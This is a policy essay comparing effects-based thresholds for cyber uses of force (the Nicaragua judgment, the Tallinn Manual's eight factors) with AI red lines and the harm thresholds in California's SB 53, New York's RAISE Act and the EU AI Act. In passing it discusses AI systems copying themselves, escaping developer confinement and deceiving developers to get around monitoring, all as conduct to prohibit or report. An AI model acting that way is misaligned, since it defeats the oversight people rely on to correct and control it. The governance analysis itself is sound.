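# Effects-based thresholds in the law of cyber operations and what they teach about AI red lines

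## Legal limits on force and the idea of an AI red line

The international law on the use of force governs when one state may use armed force against another. Most of it rests on two articles of the Charter of the United Nations, whose drafters in 1945 had armies, ships and aircraft in mind. Since the late 1990s lawyers have been working out how those articles apply to cyber operations, in which one state gets into another's computer systems and disrupts or damages them. Most governments that have taken a detailed position look at an operation's "scale and effects", asking whether it does the kind and amount of harm that would count as force if bombs or troops had done it. In 2012 the US State Department said it would probably treat a cyber operation as force if it opened a dam and flooded the land below. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), found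 no internationally accepted criteria for deciding when a cyberattack is grave enough to justify a military response.

People who want international limits on artificial intelligence have a similar drafting problem. Their proposed "red lines" are prohibitions, without exceptions, on a use, behaviour or capability of AI. Any prohibition needs a test for when it has been violated, and harm is an obvious candidate because the prohibition exists to prevent it. The law of cyber operations offers more than two decades of argument about a harm-based test. No published work seems to develop the comparison at length, so most parallels between the two fields are inferences, not tested legal opinion.

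### Two thresholds and the gap between them

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires every member to refrain from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define "force". A state that crosses this threshold has broken the law and owes reparation for the injury. The victim may respond with proportionate countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a prior wrong.

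Article 51 is narrower and applies only if "an armed attack occurs". The victim then has a right of self-defence, so it may lawfully use force, and other states may fight alongside it. The right lasts until the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for peace, has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. The Council's own powers do not depend on either threshold. Under Articles 39 to 42, it can order sanctions or military action even if it finds only a "threat to the peace".

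Most states regard an armed attack as a graver kind of use of force, so a state can suffer illegal force that is not grave enough to give it a right of self-defence. It can protest, claim reparation, go to the Security Council and take proportionate countermeasures, but Article 51 does not allow it to respond with force.

The United States does not accept that there is a gap. In its view, every illegal use of force is an armed attack and triggers the right of self-defence. In the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* (*jus ad bellum* is the law on resorting to force), Michael Schmitt, the lawyer who directed the first large study of how international law applies to cyber operations, calls this position unique and less supportable than the majority's. The gap stops a skirmish from becoming a lawful reason for war, but it also gives an aggressor some room to use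 low-level force without facing a military reply.

The distinction matters for AI because crossing the first threshold is unlawful, while crossing the second also allows the victim state to respond with force. A red line is a prohibition, so its closest parallel in the Charter is Article 2(4), but the scale-and-effects test was originally a test for armed attack.

### The Nicaragua judgment

The test comes from a case that did not involve computers. On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The court's summary of its 1986 judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, gives the facts it found. In late 1983 or early 1984 the US president authorised a government agency to lay mines in Nicaraguan ports. People paid by the agency laid them at or near El Bluff, Corinto and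 Puerto Sandino, and nobody warned international shipping. The mines injured people and damaged property. American agents also helped plan and support attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one part of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

The United States argued that it was acting in collective self-defence. It said Nicaragua had been sending arms to rebels in El Salvador and had raided Honduras and Costa Rica, so the United States was helping the victims of an armed attack. The judges therefore had to decide what an armed attack is. They applied customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, because the United States had excluded disputes of this kind under multilateral treaties, including the Charter, when it accepted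 the court's jurisdiction. They found that the customary rules on force match the Charter's in essentials.

The judges separated "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. They then considered a state that sends irregular fighters across a border instead of its own army. They held that such an operation can be an armed attack if "because of its scale and effects" it would have been one had regular forces carried it out. Otherwise it is a "mere frontier incident". The method is to imagine soldiers carrying out the same operation in place of the irregulars, and to consider how it would then have been classified.

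The phrase has since come to mean much more than this. The judges substituted one kind of fighter for another, and in that passage they did not discuss a change of weapon. They gave no figure for deaths or damage, and they used the test only to identify armed attacks. Cyber lawyers have extended the test from the fighter to the tool and, following the Tallinn Manual (the expert study that Schmitt directed), from armed attack to the lower threshold of the use of force.

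The defence failed on the facts. The court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, and that the flow of arms to El Salvador would not have been one even at its peak. The supposed victims also had not behaved like states under attack. A state that wants others to fight in its defence must declare that it has been attacked and ask for their help. El Salvador did so publicly only in August 1984, years after the American operations began.

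The court then found that the United States had used force by mining the ports, attacking the oil installations, and arming and training the contras. "The mere supply of funds" to the contras was not a use of force, although it was still unlawful interference in Nicaragua's affairs. The judges found by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken the rule against force.

If effects are what count, it is odd to treat arming rebels differently from funding them, since rebels can buy rifles with a cash grant and do the same harm. The judges instead based the distinction on a General Assembly resolution listing things that states must not do, including organising armed bands for raids into another country. Arming and training rebels fitted the list, but funding them did not. The judges did not describe this as a choice between effects and conduct, but it looks like one, because the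 ruling that gave lawyers the scale-and-effects test also used the type of act to decide what counted as force. Schmitt drew a different lesson from the same finding. He argued in 1999 that because arming and training guerrillas destroys nothing by itself, the ban on force must cover some acts that cause no physical damage, and so might cover some cyber operations that cause none. Both readings seem right, and under both, the test depends on more than harm.

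The United States refused to take part in this phase of the case, which is a reason for caution about the judgment's authority. The court had to establish the facts without American lawyers to contest them, and nobody cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses.

Two lesser rules sit below force, and the court applied both:

- **Sovereignty** protects a state's authority over its own territory, waters and airspace, so that even an unauthorised overflight violates it.
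- **Non-intervention** forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide freely, such as its political system or its foreign policy.

One act can break several rules at once. Laying the mines violated Nicaragua's sovereignty and the rule against intervention as well as the ban on force.

### "Regardless of the weapons employed"

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court wrote that the UN Charter's provisions on force do not mention particular weapons and apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Lawyers can apply the Charter to computers because of this sentence.

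If the choice of weapon cannot take an act outside the rules, then using malicious code or an AI system cannot either. But the sentence does not define which acts count as force, so a state could accept it and still hold that only physical destruction qualifies.

The same opinion also describes a different legal technique, in which states have usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction, such as biological and chemical weapons, through specific instruments. The judges found no such general ban on nuclear weapons (by eleven votes to three). A rule that applies regardless of the weapon used has therefore long existed alongside treaties that ban particular weapons, and the drafters of an AI agreement need not choose between the two approaches.

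### What an AI red line is

An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous or unethical to allow. The distinction between a use and a behaviour is important in this literature.

A ban on a *use* limits what people may do with a system, while a ban on a *behaviour* limits the system itself. Under a use ban, nobody may deploy a system for mass surveillance of public spaces, even if it is capable of it. A behaviour ban has to hold even when a user with an innocent purpose asks for the forbidden thing. In the essay's example, an AI agent must not track the neighbours' movements even if its owner wants it to for home security. Impersonation can be banned in either way. One rule forbids a person to have an AI mimic somebody,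 and another requires that the AI never pass itself off as human, whatever its instructions.

The two kinds of ban also require different enforcement. *AI red lines*, published by the World Economic Forum and written by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, explains that limits on use work like other laws about human conduct, where the authorities typically punish violations afterwards. Limits on behaviour are closer to safety rules for aircraft or nuclear plants, whose makers may have to meet design requirements before these go into service. The OECD essay is stricter. It argues that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line, because no fine can undo an irreversible loss of human control. It acknowledges that developers of today's large language models probably could not provide that proof.

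Russell and colleagues list candidate red lines, without endorsing them as regulation. These include bans on an AI system copying itself autonomously, breaking into computer systems, or advising on weapons of mass destruction. Some are easier to define than others. Whether advice on a weapon is useful depends on how much the person asking already knows. The OECD essay has the same difficulty with "power-seeking", since a system that acquires more computing power may only be doing its task, whereas self-replication involves an identifiable act.

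Other proposals concern how developers build AI. In September 2026, three civil society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce more capable successors.

States have not agreed on a common set of such limits. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a coalition of organisations and public figures had asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. In September of that year, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). In November, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries another year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported.

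AI companies also have red lines, including limits on how armed forces may use their models. These limits were central to a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that such red lines set a very low bar because they concentrate on extreme cases like fully autonomous weapons. A company's policy also does not bind a state.

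### Three ways to draw a line

Suppose a town wants to protect the children at its primary school from traffic. It could make injuring a child with any vehicle an offence. That is an effects-based threshold, which depends on the consequences of an act and not on the tool. It could forbid anyone to drive or cycle down the school's street between eight and nine in the morning. That is a conduct rule, which depends on what people do, or what they target, whether or not harm follows. Or it could forbid residents to keep a vehicle heavier than 3.5 tonnes. That is a technical threshold, which depends on a measurable feature of the tool.

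| What happens | Injury rule | Street rule | Weight rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cyclist knocks a child down outside the school at noon | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Someone drives a small car past the school at half past eight and hurts nobody | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| A builder keeps a ten-tonne lorry locked in a yard | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The injury rule covers the cyclist, whom the council may never have thought about, but it applies only after a child has been hurt. A police officer can enforce the street rule by standing on the corner, but this means fining some careful drivers and missing everything that happens at noon. The weight rule needs only a weighbridge and works before anyone drives. However, weight is a rough measure of danger, since a light car can be very fast.

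AI red lines can take any of these forms. "No AI system may cause mass casualties" would be an effects-based threshold. "No breaking into computer systems" is a conduct rule, and a cap on training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) is a technical threshold. The law on force has parallels to all three: the scale-and-effects test for effects, the ruling on guns and money for conduct, and, a little more loosely, the treaties against chemical and biological weapons for technical thresholds.

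Expected harm can also be a reason for choosing a red line. Russell and colleagues want red lines only where a violation would be a severe harm, and they also want the prohibited behaviour to be well defined and measurable. An inspector who later has to decide whether someone crossed such a line may not need to measure any harm. Under the scale-and-effects test, harm also matters when deciding whether the line was crossed. Experience with cyber operations can help to decide whether an international red line for AI should define a breach by harm, by conduct or by a technical feature.

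## How the scale-and-effects test works

The scale-and-effects test for cyber operations grew out of an academic proposal. In the late 1990s, governments had little experience of attacking each other's computers, and nobody knew when such an attack would violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force. Schmitt (1999), in *Computer Network Attack and the Use of Force in International Law*, looked for an answer in the reasons for that ban.

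Schmitt argued that states care about consequences, above all death, destruction and the risk of a wider war. But a rule based on consequences would have to specify how severe the harm must be, how to measure it, and who must suffer it. The Charter's drafters avoided these questions by banning an instrument, armed force, which nearly always does physical harm. They left out economic pressure, and the 1945 San Francisco conference rejected Brazil's proposal to include it by 26 votes to 2. Schmitt called the result "prescriptive short-hand" and admitted that it sometimes fails to track consequences. A small, brief border incursion is probably less of a threat to peace than the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 was, yet only the incursion counts as force. He thought the rule's clarity justified these occasional mismatches.

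Computer attacks made the shorthand much less reliable. The same technique might close a university network for an afternoon, burst an oil pipeline, or kill hospital patients by cutting off the power. Schmitt therefore listed six features that usually distinguish the consequences of armed force from those of sanctions or diplomatic pressure. Armed force tends to cause more severe harm, sooner and more directly, and to intrude further into the victim's territory. Its results are easier to measure, and the law presumes that violence is illegitimate unless an exception applies. Schmitt would treat a computer attack as force if its foreseeable consequences looked more like those of armed force than those of sanctions.

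He tested this on two cases. In the first, attackers disable a busy air traffic control system in terrible weather and an airliner crashes. He considered this force, even though nobody touched the aircraft's computers. In the second, attackers disrupt a university network to delay military research. He concluded that this is not force, because any loss on the battlefield would be years away and would depend on whether the researchers could recover their data and whether anyone would have paid to build the resulting weapon.

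### From Estonia to the Tallinn Manual

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, international lawyers mostly turned to terrorism. Cyber operations regained their attention in the spring of 2007, when the Estonian government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn. Riots broke out, followed by what Schmitt, in *Cyber Operations in International Law*, described as massive attacks on the country's computer networks. Most came from Russian territory. Estonia had joined NATO three years earlier, and an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all under Article 5 of the alliance's treaty. Schmitt later wrote for the Lieber Institute that government lawyers across the alliance were unprepared to say whether the cyber operations amounted to an armed attack.

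In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a military organisation in Tallinn, invited a group of lawyers to work out how existing law applied to cyber warfare. Schmitt edited the result, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). The centre is not part of NATO's command structure, and the manual is not binding on states.

Every expert had to agree to the wording of each rule, and a commentary beneath it recorded their disagreements. Jensen, in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, explains how the commentary's phrasing indicates how many experts held a view. "Some of the Experts" usually means a small minority, "a few" means one or two, and "the Experts acknowledged a view" means that none of them held it. Jensen, who sat in both groups, also reports that critics found the first group too Western. The second, which produced the 2017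 edition, included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus, but it kept the first group's rules on force without substantive change.

One person proposed the factors, directed both groups and wrote much of the later commentary on their work, so agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than agreement between texts by independent authors.

### Why the experts chose effects

Poison gas and germs do not work by kinetic force, but everyone accepts that a large enough chemical or biological attack gives the victim a right of self-defence, because of the suffering and death it can cause. The experts applied the same reasoning to malicious code. They were divided over whether the word "armed" in "armed attack" requires a weapon. The majority held that it does not, and that the test is whether the effects resemble those of a kinetic attack.

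A test based on the target would treat any hostile intrusion into a power grid, for example, as force, whatever the intruder did there. The victim would not have to wait for damage, but much spying would also count as force. States constantly break into each other's systems to read what is there, and international law does not directly prohibit espionage. The manual contains no formal argument against a target test, but the experts' position that cyber espionage is not force, however secure the system, is incompatible with one. They treated the nature of the target as one consideration among many.

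Both alternatives resemble kinds of AI red line. A cap on training compute is based on the tool, like an instrument test, and a ban on breaking into computer systems is close to a target test. Such a ban would probably raise the same problem with spying in AI negotiations, since governments that use AI to collect intelligence would want an exemption.

### Rule 69 and its borrowed standard

Under Rule 69 of the 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual, which CCDCOE's *Use of force* reproduces, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Scale is the amount of harm, and effects are the kind of harm.

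The experts borrowed this standard from the Nicaragua judgment's test for armed attacks. They reasoned that, since every armed attack is also a use of force, it made sense to assess both the same way. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) surveyed governments' published views and found that no state had objected to extending the test to uses of force and that some had defended it with the same argument.

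The argument is weaker than its reception suggests. An operation grave enough to be an armed attack is also a use of force, but it does not follow that the same test can identify less grave uses of force, just as a test for recognising lorries will not tell you which other things are vehicles. The experts needed a second, lower threshold, and they had no figure for either one.

At the extremes, they agreed that an operation is a use of force if it injures people or damages property, unless the harm is trivial, and that one causing only inconvenience or irritation never is. They also followed the court's distinction between arming a group and funding it, agreeing that a state uses force if it gives an organised group malware and the training to attack another state with it, but not if it only funds the group.

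### The eight factors

Schmitt (2017) acknowledged in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* that the experts could find no bright-line test for everything in between. They instead listed eight factors that governments are likely to weigh. Six are factors Schmitt proposed in 1999, and the group added military character and state involvement.

The manual describes these factors as influences on states' judgements, "not formal legal criteria". They are meant to help a government that is planning an operation, or has just suffered one, predict how other governments will see it.

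*Severity* matters most, and Schmitt and Pakkam describe it as the only factor that can settle a case on its own. The manual suggests asking how many people died, how large an area the attackers hit and how much damage they did there. If an operation causes no physical harm, the scope, duration and intensity of its consequences matter, and so does how much they affect critical national interests.

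*Immediacy* is how quickly an operation's effects appear. If harm arrives at once, there is no time to negotiate or prevent it, so governments worry more about sudden effects than about those that take weeks or months to build.

*Directness* is about the chain of causes between an act and its harm. An explosion harms whatever is next to it, whereas sanctions do their damage through markets, and other causes may intervene.

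*Invasiveness* is the degree to which an operation intrudes into the victim's systems against its interests. Breaking into a military network with the highest security certification is more invasive than exploiting a vulnerability in a small firm's open network. The targeted domain name can also matter, since an operation aimed at "mil.ee", the Estonian military's domain, singles out a state in a way that one aimed at ".com" addresses does not. The experts advised caution with this factor because espionage is highly invasive but does not count as a use of force.

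*Measurability* is how easily the harm can be counted. The manual's examples are the amount of data corrupted, the percentage of servers disabled and the number of confidential files taken. Governments are more willing to call a cyber operation a use of force when they can point to figures.

Under the *military character* factor, an operation is more likely to be classed as a use of force if armed forces carried it out or were its target. The experts noted that the Charter's preamble uses the term "armed force".

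*State involvement* ranges from operations by a government's own soldiers or spies to those in which it plays only a marginal part. The more closely a state is involved in an operation, the more likely others are to say that it used force.

*Presumptive legality* reflects the principle that international law permits whatever it does not forbid. Propaganda, espionage and ordinary economic pressure are presumed lawful, so a cyber operation that resembles them is less likely to count as force.

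The list is not exhaustive. Governments may also consider the political climate, the attacker's identity and record, the nature of the target, and whether the operation looks like a prelude to a military strike.

A forecast of what governments will say can also influence their positions. Denmark calls the eight factors useful reference points in its published position, and guidance that the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard issued in 2022 lists all of them. The Dutch government endorses the approach while repeating that the factors are not binding. If enough states reason this way for long enough, the forecast could become law.

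### Armed attack under Rule 71

Rule 71, which covers the higher threshold, allows a state to defend itself against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack. Whether an operation qualifies again depends on its scale and effects. The experts unanimously agreed that some cyber operations could be grave enough. They also agreed that intelligence gathering, theft and brief interruptions of non-essential services do not qualify.

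The threshold for an armed attack is unclear even for physical harm. In one passage of the 2013 commentary, any use of force that injures people or damages property qualifies. Another passage requires the harm to be "significant", and Schmitt described the agreed position the same way in 2017. The difference matters because, if any injury or damage were enough, almost every use of force that caused physical harm would also be an armed attack.

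Both groups split over operations that do great harm without injuring anyone or breaking anything. In 1999 Schmitt thought that only an operation intended to directly cause physical damage or injury could be an armed attack. He has since moved towards using factors to judge armed attacks, as he does for uses of force, but with a higher bar.

The United States recognises no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. It took this position after the Nicaragua judgment, and its lawyers discuss the factors for both as a single list. The limits on self-defence still apply, so a minor incident does not justify a major war. But doubtful cases matter more under the American view, because calling an operation force lets the victim strike back. Schmitt recommended in 1999 that lawyers resolve doubts by calling an operation force, partly because that label would not by itself permit such a response.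 His recommendation is much more dangerous if the American view is applied.

### A dam and a payment system

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency breaks into a dam's controls and opens the gates, and the flood kills 40 people. Suppose the same agency breaks into the system another country's banks use to pay one another and halts it for five days. The attack causes no physical damage, and the system resumes with its records intact.

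The experts did not assign numbers to their factors. The scores here are invented and run from 0 (unlike armed force) to 2 (like armed force).

| Factor | Dam | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | 2: 40 deaths | 1: nobody hurt, but a vital national service stops |
| Immediacy | 2: the water arrives within hours | 2: payments stop at once |
| Directness | 2: open gates, then a flood | 1: wider losses depend on how banks, firms and customers react |
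| Invasiveness | 2: a protected control system | 2: a protected financial system |
| Measurability | 2: deaths and ruined houses | 1: failed payments are countable, lost business is an estimate |
| Military character | 0: civilian agency, civilian target | 0: the same |
| State involvement | 2: a government agency did it | 2: the same |
| Presumptive legality | 2: no lawful practice resembles it | 1: economic pressure is presumed lawful, sabotage of a bank is harder to classify |

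The dam operation scores 14 out of 16, but the forty deaths recorded in the first row are enough on their own to make it a use of force. It would almost certainly be an armed attack as well.

The payment system case scores 10, but the test sets no score at which an operation counts as force. Five days without payments between banks falls between two cases in the manual. A highly invasive operation that causes only a temporary denial of service is unlikely to be force, while "some may categorize" as force a massive operation that cripples an economy. Lawyers could cite the manual for either conclusion, depending on whether they see a temporary outage or a crippled economy. Governments also differ, and Norway is more willing than most to count such harm as force.

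### Weights and comparisons

The lack of weights is a more serious problem than the payment case suggests. If a military unit broke into another country's defence ministry and copied ten thousand secret files, the effect would be immediate, direct, invasive, countable, military and plainly the work of a state, earning 2 points on each of those six factors. It would score 0 on severity and presumptive legality, for a total of 12. Simple addition would therefore rank an act of espionage, which the experts agreed is not force, above a five-day shutdown of a country's banks.

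Defenders of the test can fairly answer that nobody was supposed to add up scores. Schmitt and Pakkam explain that the factors work together and that their weight depends on the circumstances. This avoids absurd results, but it leaves the weighing to whoever applies the test. Schmitt and Pakkam also observe that governments pick the factors they like and sometimes add their own, so there is "no consensus recipe". They are somewhat reassured that no government regards its list as complete, which makes rival versions less likely to become fixed. Schmitt himself judged the standard for armed attack to be accurate as law but "of little practical use".

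Rule 69 also looks circular. It defines force in cyberspace by comparison with force elsewhere, and the Charter does not define force elsewhere. For the dam this hardly matters, because everybody knows how to classify a bomb that breaches a dam and drowns people. For the payment system the answer depends on the comparison that one picks:

- Bombing the banks' data centre would be force, but because of the explosion and not because payments stopped.
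- A naval blockade can choke an economy without destroying anything, and it appears in the UN General Assembly's 1974 list of acts of aggression.
- Financial sanctions can also cut banks off from one another, and they are presumed lawful.

Brazil's government has urged caution about such analogies. In its 2021 position, which CCDCOE reproduces, it recommended that states update their shared understanding of which acts amount to force to include cyberattacks.

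Schmitt anticipated part of this objection in 1999. He considered judging computer attacks by severity alone, without any comparison to armed force, but decided this would be a new legal standard. States had already accepted the ban on force and were more likely to accept an extension that stayed close to it. He admitted that this approach would be less clear and leave more grey cases. His argument for starting with the comparison is convincing, but it does not help a government that has to classify the payment shutdown. Schmitt said states would have to settle such cases through their own practice.

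### Which factors could carry over to AI

Nobody seems to have applied the eight factors to AI red lines, so what follows is inference.

Severity is the easiest factor to apply to AI red lines, since their purpose is to prevent severe harm. It would work better alongside the reversibility of the effects, which NATO's 2020 doctrine on cyber operations includes. A payment system can restart after five days, but people may never regain control of an AI system that has escaped. Invasiveness would suit a rule about AI systems that break into computers, and it might also apply to a system that gets out of the environment its developers confined it to.

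Measurability is useful to drafters, who should prefer breaches that an inspector can verify. But measurability, immediacy and directness are misleading guides to how serious a harm is. Schmitt chose them because they distinguish bombs from sanctions. If an AI system gives somebody useful advice about making a pathogen, the deaths may come a year later and depend on many human decisions. The advice would score poorly on immediacy and directness even if thousands died. A red line that copied these factors would be weakest against slow harms.

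An AI red line should leave out military character, a factor that helps to decide whether something resembles war, because a dangerous model is no safer when a private company builds it for civilian customers. It would also need to replace the state involvement factor. The ban on force applies only to conduct that international law attributes to a state, but private companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so a red line would have to specify whether the developer, the operator or the user is responsible.

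Presumptive legality depends on settled views about what is already lawful. Computer intrusion is a crime in many countries, but no comparable body of law covers, for example, an AI system that copies itself, so the drafters of a red line would have to create one. Forecasting has the same weakness. The Tallinn experts could predict how governments would react to a cyber operation because governments had been arguing about the use of force since 1945. Governments have no such record of judging AI incidents, so the drafters would have to turn any factors they keep into binding criteria.

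## Thresholds of harm in AI laws and proposals

Legislators have already written thresholds of harm for AI into binding law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The Tallinn experts, by contrast, never put a figure on either of their thresholds. But SB 53's figures are only one part of a long definition, and the other parts exclude a lot of harm.

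### California's "catastrophic risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities with a model will "materially contribute" to harm of that size. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the bill.

The definition concerns a risk, so it can apply before anyone suffers harm, but it does not specify how likely the harm must be. A one-in-three chance of 60 deaths is presumably material, but developers and courts would have to decide whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a million deaths is too.

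"Materially contribute" is a looser causal link than "cause". The developer can contribute by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The list presumably includes storage because thieves could steal a model that its developer never released.

The definition counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries are enough without any deaths. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The five-day shutdown of a payment system discussed earlier might not count either, even if it cost the economy several billion dollars, because lost business is not obviously damage to property.

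The July draft of California's SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text refers only to a "single incident", which makes it harder to count a series of smaller harms towards the threshold.

The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
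- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a hospital chain uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and an error kills 60 patients. The deaths exceed the threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon, do anything that would be one of the listed crimes if a human did it, or escape anyone's control, so the risk of such an accident is not "catastrophic" under SB 53. The risk that a criminal gang will use a model to shut down hospital computers while directing it at every step is probably not "catastrophic" either. The July draft covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the final version covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore combines an effects-based threshold with a conduct rule,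 as the Nicaragua judgment arguably did.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data for many different tasks). It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model's contribution was not material, and any risk from lawful activity of the federal government. An international red line that copied this last exclusion would exempt governments, the main actors that the law on force exists to restrain.

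A separate technical threshold defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many. Most of the planning duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Whether a developer has duties therefore depends on training compute and revenue, even though the duties concern potential harm. A smaller model that could help to kill thousands is outside the main rules, and the legislature acknowledged that such models may need further legislation. The whistleblower protections are slightly wider. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* repeats the harm test but applies it to any foundation model of a frontier developer.

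### Fifty people or a hundred

The July draft set the casualty figure at 100. By September it was 50, according to the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That analysis lists many ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, such as dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It does not list the lower casualty figure, which widened the definition.

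The September analysis gives a reason for choosing the three model actions. It follows the advice of an expert group convened by the governor to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already created. This is a sensible reason to include weapons advice, but it cannot set the number of deaths for a threshold, because a new pathogen that kills 40 people is as much a marginal risk as one that kills 60.

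It is not clear what would justify either of California's figures. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from -2 to 2. The experts strongly agreed that thresholds should have a justification (1.42). They only mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), on thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) or on cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Expert opinion could have produced either figure. A cost-benefit analysis would be more transparent, but it would require estimating how likely each disaster is, and the experts agreed that reliable methods for doing so are lacking (1.23).

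The September analysis describes an annual review, starting in 2027, of the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", because compute figures go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The review does not cover the harm figures. One advantage of an effects-based threshold is that it does not go out of date in this way, since fifty deaths will be as bad in 2035 as they are now.

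### Duties to plan and report

An arbitrary number is less of a problem in SB 53 than it would be in a prohibition, because SB 53 does not ban catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce those risks. Developers choose their own capability thresholds. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer whose model contributed to 60 deaths would have violated SB 53 only if it had broken one of these duties or misled the public, although it might be liable under other laws.

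California's SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts if it injures at least one person, as does a loss of control over a model. A fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

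The late amendments made the injury requirement stricter. The July text made any unauthorised access to the weights reportable, but the final text covers only access that results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this heading until it led to death or injury. By then the authorities would have lost much of their chance to prevent further harm. Effects-based thresholds are weakest in cases like this, where the theft is easy to identify but the injury may come much later or never be traceable to it.

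### New York, the European Union and the companies

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". The amendments removed both conditions. New York also requires developers to report incidents sooner than California does, within 72 hours of establishing that an incident occurred or having good reason to believe one did. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

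SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the RAISE Act was due to follow on 1 January 2027. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose federal legislation overriding them. The order did not itself displace either law, since only Congress or the courts can do that. SB 53 partly anticipates federal rules. If a federal standard is at least as strict as SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate it as an alternative way to comply.

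The European Union starts from a much lower level of harm. Article 3(49) of its AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results: a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition sets no minimum financial loss. The infrastructure criterion is more demanding, because a payment system that restarts after five days might not have suffered an "irreversible" disruption. The fundamental-rights criterion is closer to a conduct rule, because an investigator has to find a breach of a legal duty but need not measure any harm.

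Providers must also report incidents that meet this definition. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "without undue delay". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats both duties as binding and in force, although an amendment in July 2026 postponed most other duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. It also cites earlier research that compared SB 53 with the EU's Act and found that neither lets an authority escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible.

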